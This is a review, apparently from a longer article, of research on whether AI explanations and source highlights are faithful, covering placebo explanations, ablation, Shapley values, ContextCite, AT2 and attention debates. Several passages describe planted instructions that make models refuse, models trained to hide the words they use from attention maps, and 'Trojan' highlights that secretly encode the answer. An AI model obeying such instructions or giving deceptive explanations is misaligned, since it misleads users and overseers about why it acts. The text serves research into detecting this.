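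He and Liu take this as good news for designers, who could make people work a little harder at checking sources without losing their trust. But it also suggests that transparency ratings are a poor indicator of whether people have looked at the sources. In the group with pop-up cards, the average essay cited 5.4 sources, so people must have cited many that they knew only from a title and a short excerpt. Because every version displayed sources, the experiment can't show what difference displaying them makes.

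### Empty reasons and random words

A 1978 psychology experiment suggests that a reason may persuade people even if it contains no information. Ellen Langer and colleagues had an experimenter ask to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. For a small job, 60% agreed when given no reason, 94% when told the experimenter was in a rush, and 93% when told only "because I have to make copies".

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect in a diet app. They divided 30 people into three groups of ten. One group got no explanations, another got placebos such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and the third read how the app calculated calorie needs and how certain each recommendation was. Median ratings of trust and understanding were similar in the two groups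 with explanations, and mostly higher than in the group without. The app also recommended a salad for someone the instructions described as disliking salad. Four of the ten people in each group with explanations chose it anyway, compared with none in the group without.

With ten people per group, these results are only suggestive. The medians also don't show that six people strongly agreed that the informative text had made the algorithm more understandable, compared with two for the placebo. The informative text wasn't true either, because the app was a mock-up with prepared screens and no algorithm. The experiment therefore compared informative reasons with empty ones, not true and false reasons.

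Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare explanations with a placebo as well as with no explanation. Otherwise, they can't tell whether an effect comes from the explanation's content or from giving any reason at all. The laptop adviser study had no placebo. A suitable one might have read: "You said: 'rather small and portable'. So I took this into account."

The closest test of whether faithfulness matters to users is Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert's *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (2019), which used highlighted words. The researchers built three programs that labelled tweets as offensive or not, with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. Each program highlighted either the four words that had most influenced its label, four random words, or nothing. To check the highlights, the researchers reran the programs on only the four highlighted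 words. The label stayed the same for at least 97% of tweets with the influential words and for 72 to 77% with random words.

They then asked people to rate, again from 1 to 5, how well they understood the program they had seen. They had usable answers from 286 people, or about 30 for each combination.

| Program's accuracy | Influential words | Random words | No highlights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
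| 97% | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| 76% | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 3% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

Highlighting random words instead of the right ones lowered people's ratings of how well they understood the mediocre program by nearly a point. It lowered them only slightly for the best program and made no difference for the worst. Self-reported trust followed a similar pattern, and no kind of highlight raised it above the level without highlights.

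Papenmeier and colleagues suspect that mistakes made people more attentive. The mediocre program got three or four of its 15 tweets wrong, and random words would not have helped people who wondered why. Users of AI assistants may likewise pay little attention to a "Based on" line until a recommendation disappoints them.

However, random words are often implausible as well as unfaithful. If a program highlights "the" and "at", people can see that something is wrong without knowing how the program works. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would notice highlights that look sensible but had no influence, which is the danger when an assistant chooses quotations to fit its answer. Papenmeier and colleagues name this as a question for later research.

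In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues tested "bogus explanations", their term for explanations with low faithfulness and high plausibility. Participants guessed whether Eurovision songs had been winners or losers, with advice from an AI. Those who saw bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those who got no explanation. So a false reason doesn't necessarily persuade people, even if researchers consider it plausible.

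But the look of an explanation can affect how accurate people think a system is. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated how often an image-classifying program was right when its explanations made little sense to them, even though they had seen its actual results.

### Misreading the highlight itself

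Users may misread even a faithful highlight. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) coloured the words in 150 short English reviews in shades of red, with a stronger shade meaning that a word had mattered more to the model. They asked 50 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each review had been "to the model". The researchers used random shades because they wanted to know how people read the display, regardless of what it showed.

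Shade influenced the 7,500 ratings far more than any other factor, so people broadly understood the display. But at the same shade, they rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, and words in long sentences as less important. They also gave higher ratings to words with a strong positive or negative meaning, apparently because they confused what influenced the model with what would have influenced them. One person rated a red full stop only 3 out of 7 and commented that they were uncertain why it would be important. Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment about coloured punctuation relies on this reaction.

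Schuff and colleagues found the effect of word length again when they repeated the study in German with a different task, and when they replaced the random shades with scores from a real model. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced it with Wikipedia sentences. The effect disappeared when Schuff and colleagues showed the scores as bars instead of colours, presumably because a long word no longer had a larger coloured area.

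If an assistant coloured "up to" and "portable" in the same shade, the buyer would probably think "portable" had mattered more. A quotation under the answer has no shading, so the buyer has to guess how much the quoted words mattered. These experiments suggest that the guess will depend partly on how good a reason the words seem to be.

### What a rise in perceived transparency can show

The buyer's "Based on" line looks the same whether or not the recommendation depended on the quoted words, so people who use an assistant once can't rate a faithful line differently from an unfaithful one, except by chance. A larger sample would measure the average rating more precisely but still wouldn't show whether the line was faithful.

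Ratings can give indirect evidence of whether highlights are faithful if unfaithful ones also look odd, as random words do, or if people use a system long enough to notice that their wishes make no difference. But when an assistant selects quotations for their fit, unfaithful ones don't look odd. Noticing that one's wishes make no difference takes effort, and in Ding and colleagues' experiment most people didn't even move the mouse to see where a citation led.

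A rise in perceived transparency can still show that people noticed an explanation, recognized it as one and found it easy to read, which colour alone did not achieve in the laptop study. Researchers need to look at the individual questions, though, because agreement with "the adviser explained why" can rise a good deal while agreement with "I understood why" hardly changes. They also need a placebo to attribute the rise to the explanation's content.

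To test whether people's impressions reflect what a recommendation depended on, researchers would have to vary that dependence while keeping the highlights equally plausible. They could take buyers who had each stated two sensible wishes, establish by ablation which wish the recommendation depended on, and quote that wish to half of the buyers and the other wish to the rest. They could then ask each buyer what the assistant would have recommended without the quoted wish. Unlike a rating, this prediction could be checked by running the assistant again without that wish.

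## How can one test whether the model used a passage?

The usual test is ablation, in which the tester removes a passage and measures how the answer changes. The result depends a good deal on the setup.

### The procedure

The tester starts with the answer and keeps it fixed. A whole paragraph is a poor target, because its exact wording is improbable in any context, and a change of phrasing would count as much as a change of laptop. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore allow any stretch of the answer as the target, from token i to token j, and compute its probability given everything that came before it:

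p(rᵢ, …, rⱼ | C, Q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

For the laptop recommendation, the tester gives the model the conversation and the answer up to "I recommend the", then reads the probability the model assigns to the name that followed.

Next, the tester divides the context into units, such as turns in a chat or sentences in a document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly used sentences. When they tried single words, their scores predicted the effects of removal less accurately, possibly because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. The tester learns little from very large units. If the buyer had put all four remarks into one message, removing it would show only that the assistant needed to know something about the buyer.

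The tester then deletes a unit, or replaces it with something neutral, and measures the change. Anyone who can read the model's probabilities can compare them directly. Someone with only the assistant's app must ask the question many times with and without the passage, and count how often the same laptop comes up. Counting is harder with free text because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) handles this with an entailment test, which checks whether the regenerated text still implies the original statement.

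### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The benchmark *ERASER* turned this procedure into two scores for a highlight. It was designed for programs that sort texts into categories. If m(x)ⱼ is the probability that model m gives to category j for the input x, and r is the highlight, then

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

where x∖r is the input without the highlight. A large comprehensiveness speaks for the highlight, because the model became much less confident without it. A negative value means that the model became more confident, which would be odd if the highlight were the reason for the output. With sufficiency, a value near zero speaks for the highlight, because the highlight alone was enough to keep the probability up.

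Many people find it confusing that low sufficiency is good, and some later papers reverse the scores. *Sentence-Level Attribution* measures how much of the answer remains, so a good highlight there has high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness. Readers comparing figures from two papers first need to check whether high or low scores are better in each.

Longer highlights also tend to do better on both scores. A system that highlighted the entire input would get a perfect sufficiency score of zero. *ERASER* deals with this by testing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in each method's ranking and averaging the results. It also reports scores for randomly ranked words. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell whether a comprehensiveness of 0.1 is high.

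On film reviews, random words had a comprehensiveness of 0.06. Words with high attention weights, which control how much information the model takes from each word, reached 0.13. LIME, a method that ranks words by altering the input many times and observing the output, reached 0.19. But LIME's words agreed with the words people had marked hardly better than random words (0.28 against 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement), while the attention words reached 0.42. Someone who judged the rankings only by how sensible the words looked would therefore have preferred the less faithful one. However, LIME had an advantage in this comparison because it works much like the test itself.

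### Two remarks that stand in for each other

The buyer's remarks "I travel a lot for work" (u1) and "rather small and portable" (u2) overlap, so deleting only one of them can be misleading. A new set of invented probabilities shows how this overlap affects different scores. The budget (u3), the video editing (u4) and the request for a recommendation stay in the context throughout.

| Remarks about portability in the context | Probability of the recommendation |
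| --- | --- |
| u1 and u2 | 0.80 |
| u1 only | 0.78 |
| u2 only | 0.76 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

For a line that highlights u2,

comprehensiveness = 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02

sufficiency = 0.80 − 0.76 = 0.04

This is a milder sufficiency test than the one in *ERASER*, which removes everything except the highlight. An assistant that received only the words "rather small and portable" would have no indication that the user wanted a laptop.

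The highlight, u2, scores low on comprehensiveness because u1 has the same effect when u2 is missing. It scores high on sufficiency because it is nearly enough on its own. Removing one unit at a time (leave-one-out) causes a drop of 0.02 for u2 and 0.04 for u1. These add up to 0.06, but removing both remarks together causes a drop of 0.60.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide up the whole 0.60. They imagine the remarks joining the context one after another and average what each remark adds over all possible orders. Two remarks can join in two orders:

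| Order | u1 adds | u2 adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| u1, then u2 | 0.78 − 0.20 = 0.58 | 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02 |
| u2, then u1 | 0.80 − 0.76 = 0.04 | 0.76 − 0.20 = 0.56 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.29 |

By this measure, the passage quoted in the line, u2, accounts for about half of what made the assistant recommend a portable machine. But its value of 0.29 is an average, and no change one could make to the conversation has that effect. Removing u2 lowers the result by 0.02 if u1 is present and by 0.56 if it isn't.

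Shapley values can also fail to show how passages work together. Suppose the buyer had written "same budget as for my phone" in one message and "my phone cost £800" in another, and the recommendation had a probability of 0.80 with both messages but 0.20 with only one or neither. Each message would get a Shapley value of 0.30, almost the same as u1 and u2, even though the assistant needed both phone messages but only one of u1 and u2. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two cases, since removing either phone message lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.20.

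Each added passage doubles the number of versions of the context to test. Four passages need 16 versions, and 20 need more than a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) computes Shapley values for retrieved documents and notes that the exact calculation is feasible only for a small number of documents.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue against sharing credit in this way because a repeated instruction would then look like agreement among several independent sources. They score each passage by the information it gives about the output beyond what the rest of the context gives. In their example, someone asks the way to a café, one person says to turn left, and another repeats it. They say most of the credit should go to the person who said it first. Yet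 under their formula, two exact duplicates both score zero, including the first. If such a score were used to choose the laptop line, both remarks about portability would score almost zero.

Overlap of this kind is common in real documents. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about long reports, papers and slides, where a sentence often restates a figure from a chart. In one benchmark, about a fifth of the questions relied on a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as its source. Yuan and colleagues took such questions that a model had answered correctly and hid first the marked location, then every copy they had found. GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 94% correctly with only the marked location hidden, but 53% with all the copies hidden. Across the four models tested, between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only one location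 was hidden but became wrong when all were. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 questions per model, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

The obvious remedy is to remove overlapping passages together. When Yuan and colleagues used software to find the copies, hiding them as a group closed 78% of the gap between hiding one location and hiding all of them. The remedy may work less well for conversations, because noticing that a remark about business trips can replace a wish for a light laptop is harder than finding two statements of the same figure.

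### Chance and harmless edits

A tester who regenerates answers has to reckon with chance. Suppose the tester runs the conversation 100 times with u2 and 100 times without it, and the true probabilities are 0.80 and 0.78. The standard error of the difference, which is its typical size of error due to chance, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 100) ≈ 0.06

A true drop of 0.02 is only a third of the standard error, so the tester could easily find that the laptop came up more often without the quoted words. To make 0.02 twice the standard error, the tester would need about 3,300 answers per version. The joint effect of 0.60 would be obvious with 100 answers per version, because it is ten times the standard error. Reading the probabilities directly avoids this noise.

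However the tester measures the change, part of it may be a reaction that any edit could cause. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model gave a different answer to 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased a sentence in each question, the model changed its answer in 14.1% of cases. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

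They recommend comparing every edit with a harmless one that changes about as many tokens. For the laptop, the tester could reword u2 as "fairly compact and easy to carry" and see how much the probability changes. If it changes as much as it does when u2 is removed, the tester hasn't shown that the wish for portability mattered. Yang and colleagues also found that comparing probabilities reveals far more than counting changed answers. A fall from 0.95 to 0.85 is a real effect, but it doesn't change the most probable answer.

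### Testing many passages at lower cost

Leave-one-out needs a separate run of the model for every passage, and a long context may hold hundreds. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, instead removes many passages at once. It makes random versions of the context, usually 32, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half. For each version, it computes the probability p of the fixed statement and converts it into a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). The contributions of several passages are easier to add up as logits because logits, unlike probabilities, have no upper or lower limit.

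ContextCite then looks for the weights that best predict these logits:

logit ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is in the context and 0 if it isn't, and the weight wᵢ is that sentence's score. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. For the same reason, the method needs few runs. In one of their examples, 32 versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only very slowly with the length of the context.

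Even so, explaining an answer this way takes about 32 times as much computation as generating it. The runs can be done in parallel, and the same runs can be used for every statement in the answer.

To measure accuracy, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove new random sets of sentences and predict the effect of each removal by adding up the scores of the sentences that remain. They then check whether the predictions put the removals in the right order. A perfect ranking gets a value of 1. Trinh and colleagues measured values between 0.77 and 0.97 for ContextCite with three models on two sets of questions and one of news summaries.

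These are high values, but a good ranking can hide large errors. If one fits the formula to the four versions of the laptop conversation, leaving out the LASSO penalty, u1 gets a weight of 1.44 and u2 a weight of 1.33. That is better than leave-one-out, which found almost nothing. But look at what the fitted formula predicts:

| Remarks in the context | Actual probability | Predicted probability |
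| --- | --- | --- |
| u1 and u2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| u1 only | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| u2 only | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The predicted order is right, so the accuracy score is a perfect 1. But the formula predicts a drop of 0.22 from removing u2 alone, and the actual drop is 0.02. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that their formula may fail when many passages contain the same information, and advise users to hold back a few removals to check it. Checking only the ranking would have missed the error here, so it seems wiser to compare the predicted and actual values as well.

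A cheaper successor came a year later from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. Their method, AT2, uses attention weights, which the model computes anyway. A language model has many attention heads, components that each assign a weight to every earlier token. Simply averaging the weights over all heads works for some models and fails badly for others, because only some of the heads track the passages that affect the answer. AT2 learns a coefficient θ for each head and adds up the results:

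score of a passage = θ₁ × attention of head 1 to the passage + θ₂ × attention of head 2 to the passage + …

AT2 learns its coefficients from 32 ablations for each of 2,000 training examples, or about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring the passages for a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run. Even counting the training, AT2 uses less computation than 32 runs per answer after roughly 2,000 answers. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, it predicted the effects of removing passages about as well as a ContextCite-style method that used many ablations for each answer. This held even when AT2's coefficients were learned from a general collection of instructions rather than from the task at hand.

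AT2 needs access to the inside of the model, so a company can run it on its own assistant but an outside tester can't. It also learns to reproduce the results of ablation, so if ablation gives a misleading result because two passages overlap, there is no reason to expect AT2 to correct the error.

The same goes for the newest method, from *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), which estimates all the leave-one-out effects together. It fades tokens out gradually instead of deleting them, and uses the change in the output to calculate what full removal would do. If the model meets a mathematical condition the paper calls stability, the number of runs depends only on the desired precision, not on the length of the context. Experiments with Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, were consistent with the condition. The reduction in computation is impressive,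 but for the laptop conversation the method would still give the unhelpful 0.02 and 0.04.

### Do the scores match a known truth?

The accuracy figures above compare one set of removals with another. Trinh and colleagues point out that such measures favour removal-based methods. A stricter check requires cases where researchers already know which passage the answer depended on.

If a model obeys an instruction planted in its input, that instruction is almost certainly the cause of its response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used articles containing a hidden instruction to do something unrelated to the user's question, such as refuse to answer. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction highest in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. With Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of 20 handwritten instructions and 85% of 22 attacks that used computer-generated strings of characters.

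In one apparent failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about a town in New York State, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester's suicide instead of the planted text. The model still refused after the researchers removed the planted text, so ContextCite was probably right and the planted text had probably been wrongly assumed to be the cause.

Still, these cases are easy because they have three features that a laptop recommendation lacks: one sentence has a very large effect, nothing else in the article would produce the same answer, and the model would be unlikely to give that answer by default.

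Trinh and colleagues built a harder test. They trained models on computer security documents, then asked them questions, each with six passages, three from those documents and three from documents the models had never seen. They tested whether the scores from four methods, including ContextCite, could distinguish the two kinds of passage. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training also changed how the methods ranked the passages. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between the rankings before and after training ranged from 0.34 to 0.56.

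Trinh and colleagues treat the reshuffling as a fault, since a passage supports the answer whether or not the model has already learned its content. But a model that has learned a fact depends less on a passage that repeats it, so the reshuffling looks more like a correct result if one wants to know what the answer depended on.

In the same experiment, before the extra training, Trinh and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B only the passage that ContextCite had ranked highest, and the model regained 57% of the accuracy that all six passages had added. When they removed that passage and kept the other five, it lost only 7%. As in the buyer's two remarks, the passage was partly sufficient by itself but almost unnecessary alongside the other five.

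Other researchers compare scores with the sources that a dataset lists as correct. In *MaxShapley* (2025), an approximation of Shapley values that takes less computation matched these lists better than the full calculation did on two of the datasets. This would be surprising if the lists recorded which sources the model used. They more likely record which sources support the answer, so the comparison probably measures something closer to citation correctness.

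### Objections to deletion

Deleting a passage can produce input unlike the model's training data, and the model may then react to the gap rather than to the missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore accepts a deletion test as valid only if developers trained the model on inputs altered in the same way. Few assistants would meet a strict reading of that condition. But the problem is smaller when the remaining text still reads naturally. Deleting the word "small" leaves "rather and portable", which nobody would write, whereas deleting the whole remark leaves a conversation that another buyer might well have had.

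Deleting whole sentences can also cause trouble. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John, so the deletion changes who visits San Francisco as well as removing where Charlie lives. A tester can catch such cases by reading the shortened text, at least when there are only a few versions.

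In a conversation, later turns often repeat what the tester has deleted. Suppose the assistant replied to u2 with "Got it, something light that fits in a bag." If the tester deletes only u2, the model can still learn what the buyer wants from that reply. The tester can delete the reply too, to check whether the information mattered regardless of where it appeared. Alternatively, the tester can restart the conversation from the deletion and have the assistant generate new replies. This captures u2's full effect, including its effect through later replies, but the buyer's later messages may no longer fit the new replies.

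Removing a passage can have little effect if the answer itself repeats the passage's information. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age depends on a passage that gives the year of birth, but if the tester keeps the first sentence fixed, removing the passage barely affects the second. The same problem arises with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning contains "the user wants something portable" and the tester leaves it in place, u2 will seem not to matter, so the tester has to let the model write the reasoning again without u2.

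A tester could also contradict the passage instead of deleting it, for example by replacing "rather small and portable" with "as big as possible, it will stay on my desk". The recommendation's probability might then fall from 0.80 to 0.10, although deleting u2 lowered it by only 0.02. These results are compatible because deletion tests whether the assistant needed the remark to recommend this laptop, while contradiction tests whether it would have responded to a different wish. If an assistant recommends a 14-inch laptop by default when users express no preference, contradicting the remark would change its response greatly, but deleting it would change nothing. Deletion is the closer test of the claim "based on your words", because a contradiction adds new information that may cause the whole change.

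The hardest result to interpret is an output that doesn't change when a passage is removed. The passage may be irrelevant, another passage may overlap with it, the model's weights may already contain the information, or the test may have been repeated too few times to detect a change. Yuan and colleagues add that if two passages state the same fact, removing one, the other or both can't show which one the model used.

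Some evidence suggests that models use passages they don't need. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to recognize whether an answer came from the context or from the model's weights. When either would have been enough, the classifiers attributed the answer to the context in 87.1% of cases. Deleting the passage in such a case would often leave the answer unchanged. However, the classifiers make mistakes, and they did worse when the answer's exact words appeared in an unrelated passage.

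So if deleting u2 does not change the recommendation, the assistant would probably have recommended this laptop without it, given the rest of the conversation. The test does not show whether u2 played a part in producing the original recommendation.

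## Can a model's design guarantee that its highlights are faithful?

Ablation checks a highlight after the model has answered. Researchers have also tried to build models whose highlights are faithful by design. One approach displays the model's attention weights, but these guarantee very little. Another discards most of the text before the model makes its prediction. This guarantees more, but less than a reader of the highlight would assume.

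### Attention weights as explanations

In many text classifiers of the late 2010s, an encoder turned each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers. An attention layer gave each vector h a weight α, with all the weights adding up to 1, and the model based its prediction on the weighted sum:

α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

If "portable" had a weight of 0.60 and "travel" a weight of 0.01, it seemed obvious that "portable" had mattered more. Researchers coloured words by their weights and often presented the result as an explanation.

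In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) ranked words by attention and compared the result with rankings by leave-one-out and by gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in a word. On film reviews, attention had a rank correlation of about 0.44 with gradients and 0.34 with leave-one-out, where 1 is perfect agreement. On posts about baseball and hockey, the correlation with gradients was only 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other.

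Jain and Wallace then replaced a trained model's attention weights without changing anything else. In a review containing the words "what a waste of time", the model had put most weight on "waste". They found other weights that emphasized "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01, which is firmly negative. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. They argued that if such different weights give the same prediction, presenting the original ones as the reason for it is misleading. Moving the weights did change the output in some cases, such as when a model had predicted from a hospital record that the patient had diabetes, perhaps because only a few words in the record pointed to the disease.

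Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test, asking only whether attention weights correctly ranked the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of which words those vectors came from. To remove a vector, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others, then checked whether the model's decision changed. They compared removing the sentence with the highest weight to removing one picked at random. When only one of the two removals changed the decision, it was usually that of the highest-weighted sentence. But on each of their four datasets, removing that sentence left the decision unchanged at least 84% of the time. When they removed vectors in order until the decision changed, ranking them by gradients often required fewer removals than ranking them by attention.

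Both papers found that attention did much better in models without an encoder that mixes words. In Jain and Wallace's tests on film reviews, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to about 0.67 when the model processed each word separately. An encoder that reads the whole text carries information from one word to another, so the vector at "portable" may also contain information about the budget. A large attention weight at that position does not show which of the two mattered.

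Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but objected to the replacement weights, which no trained model had produced. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text. A film review averaged 179 words, which gave them about 179 weights to adjust and only one output to keep steady, so it was no surprise that they found a solution. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

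They proposed stricter tests. In one, they fixed all the attention weights at the same value. This hardly affected the sorting of news articles (a score of 0.960 instead of 0.964), so attention contributed little there and the task could not settle the dispute. In another, they trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, although the weights could not differ as much as those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately.

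They then gave various weights to a much simpler model that processed each word separately. On film reviews it scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the original model's weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to have different attention. The original weights evidently contained information about which words matter for judging a review. But this result reflects the reviews as much as the model. Weights based on human highlights might also have helped the simple model, without showing anything about what the original model used.

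Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention may serve as a plausible explanation, but that their results are a reason for caution for anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation from it.

### Hiding words from the attention map

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that developers can train a model to keep chosen words off its attention map while it continues to use them. They added a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

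penalty = −λ log(1 − total attention on the forbidden words)

The penalty is zero if the forbidden words get no attention and grows without limit as their share of the attention approaches 1. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

In one task, the models had to use biographies to tell surgeons from other physicians. Pruthi and colleagues had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so words such as "Ms." and "he" were useful clues. An ordinary model put 50.3% of its attention on these words and was right 96.4% of the time. A model trained with the penalty put only 0.08% of its attention on them, with the same accuracy. A model given biographies without the gender words reached only 93.3%, so the penalized model must still have been using them.

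Three graduate students looked at 50 predictions from each version, with words highlighted by attention. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the penalized model's. They also rated how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4. The ordinary model's highlights scored 3.00, and the penalized model's misleading highlights scored 2.67. Three raters are very few, but they agreed almost perfectly.

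Pruthi and colleagues also found how the models did it. When the encoder mixed information between words, information about gender moved into the vectors of neighbouring words before the attention layer. In a related task, guessing a person's gender from a biography, they set the attention on the pronouns to zero after training, and the model was still right more than 99% of the time. A model without such an encoder made the pronouns' vectors longer instead. A vector of length 100 with a weight of 0.01 adds as much to the sum as a vector of length 2 with a weight of 0.50, but looks negligible on the attention map.

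In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey and Vashisht (2022) found that even ordinary training, with no deliberate effort to deceive, can produce accurate models whose attention fails to reveal the relevant part of the input. Training methods that encourage the model to concentrate its attention on a few parts of the input helped.

With large language models, there is also no single attention map to show, because each of the many layers has many attention heads and mixes information before the next layer computes its weights. AT2, the 2025 method described earlier, learns how to combine the heads from the results of ablations, so its claim to faithfulness rests on the ablations and not on the model's design.

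Researchers still use attention as a partial explanation in smaller systems. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) agrees with Wiegreffe and Pinter and treats attention to the sentences of a legal case as useful evidence. But it also removes the sentences with the most attention to see whether the prediction changes. Using attention as a quick guess about what to test seems the right approach.

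### Select first, then predict

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola had proposed a stricter design in 2016, in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. It works in four steps:

1. A model called the selector reads the whole text and marks some of the words.
2. The program removes all the other words.
3. A second model, the predictor, receives only the marked words and makes the prediction.
4. The user sees the prediction with the marked words as the highlight.

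Lei and colleagues trained the two models together. The usual training method relies on gradual changes, but a word is either selected or not, so they used reinforcement learning instead. The selector tries out selections, and training favours those that lead to good predictions. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) note in *UNIREX* that such training can be unstable.

FRESH, from 2020, avoids the problem by preparing the selector and the predictor one after the other. In the version that Chan and colleagues tested, an existing attribution method scores the words, and the predictor learns to use only the top-scoring ones. Jain, Wiegreffe, Pinter and Wallace, who came from both sides of the attention debate, developed FRESH together, and it does not rely on attention weights being faithful.

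This design is appealing because if the predictor receives only "rather small and portable", nothing else the buyer wrote can reach it directly. The program removes the other words before the predictor's encoder runs, so the encoder can't mix in information about the budget, as it could with attention.

The design can reduce accuracy. When Jacovi and Goldberg compared such systems with similar models that had the full text, FRESH made about 15% more errors on film reviews and 50% more on news topics, but no more on a reading-comprehension task. Chan and colleagues also point out that the guarantee covers only sufficiency, not comprehensiveness. If "rather small and portable" had been missing from the input, the selector could have passed on "I travel a lot for work" instead.

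### A highlight the predictor used, for a reason nobody sees

Jacovi and Goldberg raise a deeper objection in their 2021 paper on social attribution. The selector reads the whole text and is trained on whether the final prediction is right, so it can predict the answer itself and pass it on through the highlight.

Most crudely, the selector could use position as a code, marking words near the beginning of a review if it is positive and near the end if it is negative. The predictor could then go by position and ignore what the words mean. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a "Trojan explanation". To test whether it was possible in practice, they trained another program to guess a system's decision from the positions of the marked words alone. The program was right 69% of the time for Lei and colleagues' method on film reviews, compared with 50% by chance, and 54% of the time for FRESH.

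These figures show that the patterns contain information about the decision, but not that the predictors used it. The patterns may also contain this information without any code, for example if people tend to put praise and complaints in different parts of a review. Jacovi and Goldberg claim only that the design doesn't rule out such codes.

The selector can also mislead without using a code. Their example is an invented review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose that in the training data "Iran" is a more reliable sign of a negative review than "disappointed", since people also write "not disappointed". Suppose also that the developers trained the selector to imitate human highlights, and that people would rarely mark "Iran" as a reason for disliking a film.

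The word "Iran" leads the selector to classify the review as negative. The selector then marks "disappointed", because that is the kind of word people mark in negative reviews. The predictor has learned that a review is negative whenever it receives "disappointed". This held in training because the selector passes the word on only when it has already classified the review as negative. The system outputs "negative" and highlights "disappointed".

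Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" makes the verdict positive, even though "disappointed" is still in the review. Yet the highlight meets the usual definition of faithfulness for these systems, because "disappointed" was the only word the predictor received. A reader would conclude that the system had made an innocent mistake about one word, when in fact it was biased against films about Iran.

Ablation would expose this if the tester removed words from the original review and reran both models. If the tester deletes words only from the predictor's input, "disappointed" will appear to be the entire reason. The design guarantees that the predictor used only the highlighted words, but finding out which words the selector used still requires a test.

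Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a highlight must also match what readers take it to mean. The select-then-predict design guarantees neither a true summary nor true evidence. A selector that knew nothing about the task could perhaps produce true summaries, but Jacovi and Goldberg knew of no system with such a selector.

### Contrastive highlights

Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy reverses the order of selection and prediction. The model first makes its prediction from the full text. The selector then looks for a highlight that leads the same model to the same prediction when it sees nothing else, and the program verifies the match. The highlight can't have influenced the prediction, because the prediction came first, and there is no loss of accuracy. But Jacovi and Goldberg present the highlight only as evidence, not as a summary.

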